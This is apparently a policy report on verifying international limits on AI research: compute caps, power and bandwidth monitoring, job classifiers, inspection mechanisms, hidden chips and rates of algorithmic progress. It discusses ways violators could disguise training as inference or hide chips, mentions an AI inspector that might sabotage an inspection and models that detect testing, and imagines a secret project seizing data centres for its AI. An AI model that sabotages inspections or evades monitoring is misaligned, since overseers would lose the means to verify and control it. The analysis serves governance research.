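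DeepSeek distilled much of R1's ability into a 32-billion-parameter model using between a sixtieth and a thirtieth of the operations that R1-Zero needed. A treaty is therefore more likely to catch the developer that first makes an improvement like R1 than those that copy it.

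## Why a limit on research means inspecting its content

To enforce a training-run cap, inspectors have to find out whether a number of operations exceeded a limit, but to enforce a research limit, they have to find out what a piece of work was for. Suppose an engineer tests a new data filter by training small models with and without it. The experiment is safety research if the filter removes instructions for growing dangerous viruses, but it is the kind a treaty might forbid if the filter removes badly written pages so that the model learns faster. Both experiments need the same chips for the same number of hours, and most of the code is identical, so an inspector would have to read the filter to tell them apart.

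Ordinary software work raises the same problem. An AI system that rewrites a program to use less memory could be improving a video game or a training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Once governments agree on a threshold, inspectors can concentrate on the compute above it. Nobody has written an equivalent definition for research. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. The MIRI draft separates banned research from controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, so someone would have to decide which category each project belongs in.

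Governments could avoid many of these decisions by banning all new training, since inspectors would then only need to tell training from other uses of a chip. But the ban would also stop safety researchers from training models, and AI systems could still work on new methods without training anything. Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be harder to enforce than such a ban.

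### What power and network traffic reveal

An outsider can often tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its electricity use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers put a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the model's weights. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a hardened detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training, although it had never seen that disguise before.

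This result is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought power measurements would probably not be enough against a determined government. But it comes from one chip, and the classifier has only three categories. It counts both forbidden and permitted experiments as training, and it counts an AI system's work as inference whether the system is designing a better training method or answering a customer's complaint.

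Inspectors could also limit what chips can do by slowing the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart's proposal divides a data center into groups of 128 chips. Within a group, the chips exchange data at full speed, but very little data can pass between groups. This would hinder training more than inference, because training across groups involves far more traffic.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. During training, each group processes a batch of text in 6.2 seconds and then must share an update for every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes per batch, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. During inference, only text has to enter and leave the group. At 40,000 tokens a second and 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than during training.

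Better training methods could shrink this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could share updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce training traffic to 13.1 megabytes a second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would make even this training about 100 times slower. Inspectors could enforce the limit with cameras and special network switches, without seeing any code, weights or data. Loading Llama at that speed would take 75 days, so the switches would have to allow occasional fast transfers. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have the system ready in less than two years.

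A company could comply with the bandwidth limit and still use its whole data center for automated research into better algorithms. A thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second each would produce about 106 kilobytes of text a second, which is within the limit even if all of it left the group. The agents could also run small experiments inside the group. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s take less than six hours to perform 10^21 operations, which is enough to develop about half of the innovations on Barnett's list.

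### A million jobs a day

To find forbidden research among permitted work, inspectors would need to examine the content of the jobs that chips run. A large data center runs too many for people to read, so software would have to do most of the sorting. Suppose a site runs a million jobs a day, 100 of them forbidden. A classifier catches 99% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones. Each day it produces

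true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. If each alarm takes a person an hour to check, the site needs about 1,260 reviewers working eight-hour days and reading the company's private work. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 permitted jobs.

Enforcing a cap would be easier, because inspectors could ignore every job too small to matter. If only 50 of the million jobs were large enough, the same classifier would produce one false alarm every two days. Inspectors enforcing a research limit can't ignore small jobs, because one of them may test an important idea.

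However, inspectors can detect a forbidden project without catching every job in it. Suppose all 100 forbidden jobs belong to one project, and inspectors adjust the classifier so that it catches only 5% of forbidden jobs but wrongly flags only one permitted job in 100,000. They would get about five true alarms and ten false ones a day. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance of missing all 100 jobs would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But they probably wouldn't be, because a violator who found a working disguise could use it for every job. These error rates are also invented, and nobody can measure the real ones until governments define what the classifier should look for.

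### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's catalog includes many ways to investigate research besides classifying jobs. He groups the mechanisms by target:

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
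| Declared organizations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; monitoring of chip-design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI models; controlled workplaces |
| Use of declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of inference; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; restriction of chips to approved models |
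| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing the spread of such AI; preventing the spread of algorithms and data |

Scher acknowledges that five of these, including all three in the last group, aren't verification in the usual sense. They make violations less likely but provide little evidence about whether one has happened.

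He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. A whistleblower program doesn't require access to any site, but it requires someone who knows about the project, a safe way to report it, and a good reason to take the risk. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. These incentives would work less well on a small group of researchers who believe in their work, or on the few carefully chosen staff of a state project.

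Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring and chip rentals, intercept messages, and recruit informants. They might also catch researchers who publish forbidden results out of conviction. A competent state project is harder to find, because it would avoid leaving public clues and might already own its chips. If an agency found a lead, inspectors could seek a warrant to search for the notes and experiment records that researchers usually keep. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, so inspectors may need political support as well as legal authority.

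At declared organizations, the most promising mechanism is AI review of code. An AI would screen a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, then report only what bears on compliance. For example, it might tell inspectors that a file contains a new training algorithm without showing them the algorithm. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code, that nobody could trick the AI, and that the AI was competent and wasn't trying to sabotage the inspection.

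This would be most useful against known companies. It would miss a secret state project and employees who did forbidden work on personal computers. Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices and, if that isn't enough, secure workplaces where researchers can't bring their own devices. Inspectors could also work at the company full-time, as US nuclear regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

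Companies could register their research plans in advance. A researcher who then ran an unregistered experiment would find it harder to claim an honest mistake. But reviewers would have to predict what a project might lead to, which is difficult even for the people doing it. Inspectors could instead test finished models for improvements that the permitted research doesn't explain. Such a test can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

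Inspectors could review training runs on declared chips for new methods, which would make it harder to apply a secret discovery at scale. To catch the research itself, they would have to monitor inference. Classifiers would scan every prompt, use of an outside tool and answer for signs that an AI system was doing forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything.

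A user could disguise forbidden research as something else or run it on unmonitored chips. Because inference needs relatively few chips, Scher thinks inspectors could be confident in monitoring only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Chips that run only approved models would give users fewer opportunities to cheat, but each chip would have to prove which model it was running. Copy protection on films and software, the closest precedent, has a poor record.

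The most ambitious non-proliferation measure is to stop developers from making AI that can do AI research. Scher's example is a rule that would cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. Inspectors would need access to both the data and the model. The rule might make models worse at ordinary programming, and nobody can yet prove from a failed test that a model lacks an ability. The rule would also come too late for anyone who already had a capable model.

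Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Code review and inference monitoring both require inspectors to know where the work takes place, so a state with undeclared chips can avoid them. To detect such a violation, inspectors would have to rely mostly on informants and intelligence.

### Fewer witnesses

Whistleblower programs, interviews, lie detectors, sting operations and signed statements all depend on people who know about the research. Automation would reduce the number of such people. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is more than 99%. If AI systems do most of the research and only ten people know about it, the chance is less than 10%.

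Automation could also make the research easier to monitor. Many people would object if an inspector recorded everything a human researcher wrote and said, and some courts might forbid it. Scher notes that equally intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. Monitoring AI systems could also be more complete, because a person can have an idea and tell nobody, but an AI system has to use a chip to work on one. Inspectors could record the system's prompts and outputs if that chip were monitored.

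This advantage doesn't apply to chips that inspectors don't know about. Today, a violator usually needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, Scher argues, a violator will need only chips, so any chips that inspectors have missed will become more dangerous.

Monitoring an AI system's work also means monitoring its users. Inspectors looking for forbidden research in a company's inference records could find its business plans, its customers' medical questions, or government secrets. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research.

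### Transparency against security

Daley worries that inspections expose secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it the central political challenge for some agreements.

Verifying a research limit exposes more secrets than verifying a cap, because a count of operations isn't enough. To prove that it did no forbidden research, a government may have to show inspectors code, plans and results that a rival would want to steal. Inspectors who read a new method to decide whether it is forbidden also learn how it works.

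*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests having computers, rather than people, examine sensitive information. Governments would install verification hardware in their data centers and build another data center that both sides had checked, where computers could examine the information without exposing it. The report estimates that states could not verify rules about data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that the rules also cover military and intelligence work.

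Such hardware could show that a company had run the code it declared, but deciding whether that code was forbidden research would still take judgment. If software made that decision, both governments would have to trust it to recognize ideas nobody had seen before, and neither could fully explain an accusation without revealing some of the secret research.

### Total research transparency

Plan A would avoid much of this conflict by making the research public. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, names total research transparency as its second principle, after buying time. He wants AI projects to share their research this way instead of hoarding secrets to stay ahead of each other, as they do now.

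Frontier developers would publish almost all their algorithms, code and experimental results immediately. They would keep model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information secret. All experiments and training would take place in research data centers monitored by American and Chinese auditors. Other data centers could only run approved models. AI systems that did AI research would have to stay in the research centers, where members of the public could also buy chip time and run experiments.

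To stop anyone from stealing weights, the research centers would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and everything they sent would become public. Someone using all of that capacity could still copy a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about two weeks. The public record therefore matters at least as much as the speed limit, because it would give other people a chance to notice the theft.

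Publishing the research would make a vague rule easier to enforce. Researchers at rival companies have the expertise to recognize a violation and a reason to report it. They could also object to work that broke the spirit of a rule but not its wording. A violator might learn what a small team of auditors usually checks, but couldn't predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might run.

Making all research public would also reduce the incentive to break the rules. For example, a company might develop a model whose reasoning people can't read, because it fears that a rival is already doing so. With public research, the company could see whether any declared rival was working on such a model. It would also gain less from developing one, since others could copy the design immediately. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan also has the broader aim of spreading power across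 more companies and countries.

The main drawback of publishing research is that covert projects could read it too. Plan A roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and auditors released edited reports, and 14% if researchers couldn't leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. Plan A still favors total transparency, because it considers bad regulation a bigger concern than covert projects. Its main protection against leaks is to limit how many new algorithms researchers discover.

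AI companies would also lose valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China, so the authors expect both to resist. Developers might avoid safety studies that could embarrass them, since they would have to publish the results.

Even if everyone can see a piece of research, they may disagree about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, discusses an example from the plan's scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the research, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to sign a deal with no better way to settle disputes. One of the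 plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that even an unstructured deal would improve on the status quo.

The critic also objects that governments could read almost everything people did with AI. Plan A would let some chips serve customers without keeping records, but would guarantee this for only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private, and that most alternatives would make surveillance worse. But more privacy would leave more places to hide automated research, unless the models on the private chips were too weak to do it.

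### Tools that don't exist yet

IFP wants the United States to develop verification technology that would let governments restrict dangerous research without shutting down other work or publishing everything. The technology would include power meters, secure chips, and a way to rerun a small sample of jobs to check that companies had described them accurately. For a research limit, the most useful tool would be an AI inspector that both sides trusted. It would read a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, then erase its memory.

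None of these technologies is mature. Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by what IFP calls an optimistic count. The five-year estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes a much more serious effort than the current one.

IFP proposes a consortium, led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to build and test the technology. Researchers would need their own hardware because they must be free to tamper with it and even break it. A single rack of advanced equipment can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

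The consortium would also run a contest between teams with their own small clusters. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then compete for prizes by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This would be a much better test than a laboratory demonstration because the cheaters would adapt to the inspectors' methods. The contest could also cover limits on research, but someone would first have to define forbidden research in a way that both sides could apply.

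IFP then wants the consortium to build a pilot data center that combines the best tools at a reasonable cost. IFP also recommends separate research programs at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests in the 1960s. Intelligence agencies would meanwhile get better at finding undeclared data centers.

IFP thinks governments would probably need large-scale inspections or data-center shutdowns if they wanted a reliable agreement before these tools were ready. It warns that pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". Inspectors can verify a shutdown even if they can't tell dangerous research from ordinary work on the same chips, because they only need to check that the chips are off.

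## Whether using the progress needs computing that can be detected

Inspectors who can't recognize forbidden research might still be able to stop anyone from using the results. To use a new training method, someone has to test it on large models, train a full model with it and run that model, and each step requires chips. Governments that controlled the chips could tolerate some undetected research, much as they can tolerate physicists knowing how a nuclear weapon works so long as they control the enriched uranium. This argument is strongest for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, as the Transformer's largely did.

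### Testing, training and running

A violator might find a promising method on a single server and want to use it to train a model as good as one that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today. Many such methods scale poorly, so the violator would want to test it at a larger scale first. A test at a hundredth of the full size would take 5 × 10^24 operations, which would occupy about 4,800 H100s for a month and draw 6.7 megawatts. Satellites could miss a site that size, but the MIRI draft would require its owner to register it, and the run would be five times the threshold for the draft's ban.

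A violator who hides the test has a working method but still no model. The knowledge is useful even so, because the violator can pass it to someone with more chips. An impatient violator could skip the test and go straight to the full run, but would risk wasting months of scarce chip time.

The full run needs the most chips at once. With existing methods, it takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days and 225 megawatts. A more efficient method lowers those numbers, which makes the run harder to detect. If the new method is ten times as efficient, the violator needs 16,000 H100s and 22 megawatts, which is enough for satellites to find if the chips are all in one place. If it is a hundred times as efficient, the violator needs only 1,600 H100s and 2.2 megawatts, and the search depends on the chip registry again. Single discoveries that good are rare, since most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues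 tested gave less than a twofold gain.

If the run stays hidden, the violator ends up with a file of model weights. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1,340 gigabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Inspectors who found the data center a month later could shut it down, but they couldn't be sure of finding every copy of the weights.

How many chips the model needs after that depends on what it is for. A public chatbot needs a lot of them, and its existence is public. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Running a few thousand copies for one purpose, such as breaking into computer networks or designing weapons, takes far fewer. At the earlier estimates of 100 to 5,200 H100s per thousand agents, 5,000 copies would need between 500 and 26,000 H100s, or at most about 1.5% of OpenAI's capacity. Those chips would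 draw between 0.7 and 36 megawatts, so satellites might or might not find them. Because copies can work around the clock, 5,000 of them would do the work of about 22,000 people if each did as much in an hour as a skilled employee.

If inspectors miss this stage too, they can only look for the effects, such as a wave of unexplained break-ins or a weapon that a country shouldn't have been able to build so soon. That leaves little time to respond. Inspectors therefore have the best chance of catching a violator in time during large-scale training.

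### Reviewing training code for new methods

Scher bases one of his proposals on this. Anyone training a model on a monitored cluster would submit the code to inspectors, either for every run or only for runs above some size. An automated reviewer could do most of the reading so that inspectors wouldn't learn the developer's secrets. It would check that every algorithm in the code was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. If it found a new and relevant algorithm, somebody had probably done forbidden research, and inspectors could try to find out who.

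The proposal turns a research limit into a check on declared chips. Inspectors only have to decide whether a particular program contains a method that nobody knew when the agreement began, rather than reconstruct what thousands of researchers have been thinking about. It doesn't matter whether the developer invented the method, stole it, or got it from a secret project.

Verifiers would also have much less to read than if they had to search through a million jobs a day. At 40% utilization, a site with 200,000 H100s could complete at most about seven runs of 10^24 operations a day, or about 690 runs of 10^22, the size at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft.

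Scher expects a violator with a small secret cluster to want to use large monitored ones, because training takes so much compute. The review would prevent that, so the violator could use only the chips it had hidden.

To check a company's code for forbidden methods, inspectors would need a list of the methods already known, but nobody outside the leading companies knows everything those companies use. Each company would have to register its unpublished methods when the agreement started, or inspectors couldn't tell an old trade secret from a forbidden discovery. A company might also register a few half-finished ideas so that it could complete them later. Inspectors would also need proof that the chips ran the code they had read.

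A new method may not be recognized as one at first. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that made its AI smoother to use. The Indian regulator approves. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although the standard benchmarks don't show it, and the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the work. By the time American regulators make any progress with their Indian counterparts, European developers and two American companies have probably copied the technique. To reverse this, the president would have to threaten other world leaders during a week when he is also dealing with a war and an environmental conference.

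The commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way, but concedes that good AI assistants might help the regulators. The story is fiction and the factor of two is a guess. But the regulators in the story fail even though nobody hides any chips, because they can't agree in time on whether the technique matters. They would face the same decision if they reviewed training code.

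Scher acknowledges the review's main limit, which is that it covers only monitored chips. It can't stop someone who both develops a method and trains with it in secret data centers. He still considers the review one of the most valuable of his 28 mechanisms, because most plausible agreements would put all the largest data centers under monitoring.

### Better use of models that already exist

Reviewing training code also does not reveal progress that involves no training. People can get more out of a finished model by giving it better tools, dividing a task among several copies, or letting it try many times.

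Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can check the answers, as it can when the task is to make a piece of software run faster. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^n

which reaches 92% after 50 attempts. If the model has 32 billion parameters and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, one H100 running at 10% of its full speed can make all 50 in a little over five minutes. Nobody has trained anything, and the weights are the same as before. An observer would see a user asking the same question 50 times.

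Repeated attempts can only help so much. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs more than 2,500 of them to reach the same 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and if it never succeeds, repetition is useless. Many tasks also have no reliable way to check which attempts succeeded. A violator who wanted a model with an entirely new ability would probably still have to train one.

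A discovery would be more worrying if it improved a model whose weights are already public. Another commenter on Plan A objects that publishing all research assumes no new technique will make existing open-weight models too dangerous, and doubts that this assumption is safe. If such a technique appeared despite Plan A's limits on algorithmic research, anyone who had downloaded a suitable model could try it, and inspectors would have no large run to look for. Governments that approved a list of safe models would have to allow for what people might later learn to do with them.

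### Forbidden work on declared chips

A company can run a few thousand copies of a model on declared chips, among its ordinary business, without needing hidden ones. If it normally ran five million sessions at once, an extra 5,000 would increase the total by a tenth of a percent.

Rerunning a random sample of jobs would catch a company that trained a model while claiming to serve customers. If inspectors reran one job in a thousand, a company that had misdescribed 3,000 jobs would have a 5% chance of escaping detection. But a rerun confirms only that a certain model turned a certain input into a certain output, so a job that produced a design for a forbidden training method would still pass.

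Inference is also hard to separate from training, because distillation and reinforcement learning both use inference to produce large numbers of outputs from an existing model. A violator could generate these outputs on declared chips, where this would look like ordinary use, and do the training elsewhere. Limits on the data that leaves a site would stop someone from stealing a large model much more easily than they would stop someone from removing text. DeepSeek's entire set of distillation examples would take up about 9 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

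To catch either kind of misuse, inspectors would again have to monitor what the models were writing.

### How many chips could stay hidden

The estimate that Plan A could trace 98.5% of chips comes from Astral Codex Ten's unofficial account. It assumes that the two governments could find chips outside the largest data centers through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The project's own supplement on covert projects instead gives a range, for a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. If China did this competently and the United States enforced the plan competently, the supplement estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten treats as missing is just above the pessimistic end of that range.

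The project's median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalent chips, with no deduction for the chance that somebody finds the secret project. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has only about 500,000, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research and development.

The table converts these estimates, using the world total for 2029 and the earlier assumptions about power and utilization. The last column assumes the chips work together as well as they would in one building. In practice, spreading them out would make them less efficient.

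| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Power | Sites of 10 megawatts | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end of range) | 0.1% | 280 MW | 28 | 72 days |
| 500,000 (scenario branch) | 0.25% | 700 MW | 70 | 29 days |
| 1.5 million (median before detection) | 0.75% | 2,100 MW | 210 | 10 days |
| 2.8 million (high end of range) | 1.4% | 3,920 MW | 392 | 5 days |

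The percentages are less reassuring than they sound because the projects are so large. The median project would have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. Even the smallest could exceed most of the proposed caps within 90 days, and the other three could exceed the highest, 10^27 operations.

Plan A expresses less concern because it compares the secret project with the rest of the world. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about a two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else was spending on AI research, and Plan A considers compute a key driver of progress. This gives good reason to think the secret project would fall behind, but little reason to think it would be harmless, particularly if published algorithms let it make better use of its chips.

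Such a project would also be hard to keep secret. The authors think someone would very likely detect one with 500,000 H100-equivalents, though they are less sure of this than of their claim that better lie detectors and monitoring would settle the matter by 2040. Chips made in 2029 will do more work per watt than an H100, so the real sites would be fewer or smaller than those in the table. Automation would reduce the number of scientists who know the secret, but 70 sites would still need many people to guard them and to maintain hardware such as power supplies. If each site had 20 technicians and guards, and each of those 1,400 people had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 75%.

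Recent smuggling provides a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled to China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power has left no public evidence. If each of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch's worldwide count were worth one H100, 660,000 would be about 3% of the total, twice the share that Astral Codex Ten expects to go missing. The chips vary in speed, so the true share could be quite different.

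The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A because American officials had to enforce the export rules without China's help, whereas Plan A would put auditors from both countries in the chip factories and data centers. A smuggled chip may also be in an ordinary data center that China would declare under an agreement. Even so, China would begin any agreement with many chips whose owners had practice hiding the chips' origins.

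### Whether a hidden minority of chips would be decisive

In the same discussion of Plan A, one of the plan's authors argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under the plan but might gain a lot if the world stopped AI development. He imagines a long halt in which governments have dismantled the chip industry. By 2040, negotiations about restarting are making no progress. Meanwhile, the secret project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research.

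The commenter who invented the Indian dataset favors such a halt and disagrees. He puts the chance that spies would uncover the project at more than 70%, and expects that other governments, having just blown up their own chipmaking machines, would bomb it. He also thinks, though he isn't certain, that most chips break after about five years of use, and a secret project couldn't easily buy more. If half failed every five years, a project that began with 500,000 chips would have 125,000 after ten years, and according to Astral Codex Ten it would need longer than that to gain a decisive advantage.

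His other argument is that a secret AI, once built, would still need robots, factories and more chips, unless it could build something like an invincible army in a basement. Other countries would notice those in a world that had given them up. But in Plan A's world, robots and giant data centers are everywhere, so the secret project could try to seize some of them and put its smarter AI in charge.

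The two sides are considering different advantages. Under a halt, the secret project's AI could be far ahead of everyone else's but would have little equipment to work with, whereas under Plan A it would have a smaller lead but more equipment to take over. Neither case is very reassuring if an AI can do decisive damage without equipment of its own, for example by attacking computer networks, because a few thousand copies might then be enough.

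### Which violators need chips that inspectors can see

The reply mostly holds for a small group of researchers. Eight H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, a twenty-thousandth of the number in the frontier run described above, and could run between one and 80 agents. The group might get more out of a downloaded model, or publish what it found, but it would need someone else's chips for anything larger. If those chips belonged to a declared company, a review of the company's training code might reveal the method.

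For a known company, it is partly true that using the progress needs computing that can be detected. A company that wants to sell a better model has to train it on declared chips and let customers use it, so inspectors can review the code and test the result. But the company can also run its existing models on forbidden research alongside its ordinary work. To detect that, inspectors would have to read what the models were writing, and the company would have good reason to object.

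A secret state project could use the progress without being detected through its computing if Plan A is roughly right about how many chips a competent government could hide. The project could test, train and run its models at sites that inspectors don't visit. It would be slower than its declared rivals, and a spy or a disgruntled technician might expose it, but checks on declared chips would give the other side no evidence about it either way. A state that could hide only a few thousand chips would be much more constrained, because it couldn't train a frontier model with today's methods. It might not need to, though, since a few thousand chips are enough to run a stolen one.

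## How falling computing requirements shorten the time to respond

A violator who needs 160,000 H100s today may need far fewer in a few years, because better methods and data keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Inspectors who can now detect the use of a forbidden discovery could lose that ability even if nobody hides more chips. A cap fixed at 10^24 operations also permits a more capable model each year.

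### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a capability takes C0 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, the capability takes C0/r^t operations. Setting this equal to the cap C gives the time until the capability fits under it:

t = ln(C0/C) / ln(r)

If the computing requirement starts at C0 = 5 × 10^26 and has to reach C = 10^24, it must fall 500-fold. If it falls threefold each year (r = 3), that takes ln 500 / ln 3 = 6.21/1.10, or about 5.7 years.

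The table gives the wait for four published rates. It also shows when the run would fit in a 10-megawatt site, the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and when it would fit on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. These two columns assume a 90-day run.

| Yearly fall in requirements (r) | Years until a 10-megawatt site is enough | Years until the run fits under a cap of 10^24 | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
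|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to Scher and Thiergart, so at r = 3 the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold each year.

Governments could lower the cap as computing requirements fall. At r = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP within four years to block the same capability. At r = 6, it would have to drop below 10^21 FLOP, and eight H100s can complete a training run of that size in less than four days. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that governments would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

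### Where the four rates come from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the lowest rate from 231 models, using tests of how well each one predicted text. Their data run from 2012 to 2023. They started with a formula that relates a model's errors to its number of parameters, N, and its quantity of training data, D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

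"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data. The formula counts both for more each year, as if newer models were larger and had more data than they really did, and the speed of that apparent growth measures algorithmic progress. Based on a comparison of about 90 versions of the formula, the paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The cap of 10^24 FLOP would last until the compute needed had fallen 500-fold. That is about nine halvings, which would take between 3.7 and 10.5 years across the confidence interval.

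The rate of 6 comes from a different method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests and 179 models into one capability score, then assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. Comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

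The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family gives a rate of 4 and another gives 20, within a full range of 1 to 50. The central estimate implies that scores would rise by about 0.3 a year if training compute stopped growing. Leading models gained about 0.55 a year while their compute was growing. If both figures are right, freezing the size of training runs would slow progress by less than half.

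The two highest rates are Scher's estimates in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by capability score. For each level, he recorded the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date and drew a line through those records. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Because there were so few models at each level, the slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

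One critic, in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the results. Scher removed both and got rates of 16× and 44× per year, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the rates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests. Newer models also spend more time thinking before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. But he agreed that 3× per year was too low, and he forecast that the computing requirement for one capability level would fall 13-fold in a year.

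The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study covers only pre-training, while the later ones capture some of the gains from post-training. Scher also measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, which they can do faster by distilling the leader's model. His rates are therefore the better guide for a capability that exists when a treaty begins. A slower rate is more likely for a capability that nobody has reached yet, because developers have no model with that capability to distill.

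Any of these rates might fall if a treaty stopped training runs from growing, because part of the measured progress came from a few old methods that help more at larger scales. Using the results of Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that computing requirements fell by a factor of 2.23 a year for runs of about 10^23 operations. At that rate, the cap would last almost eight years.

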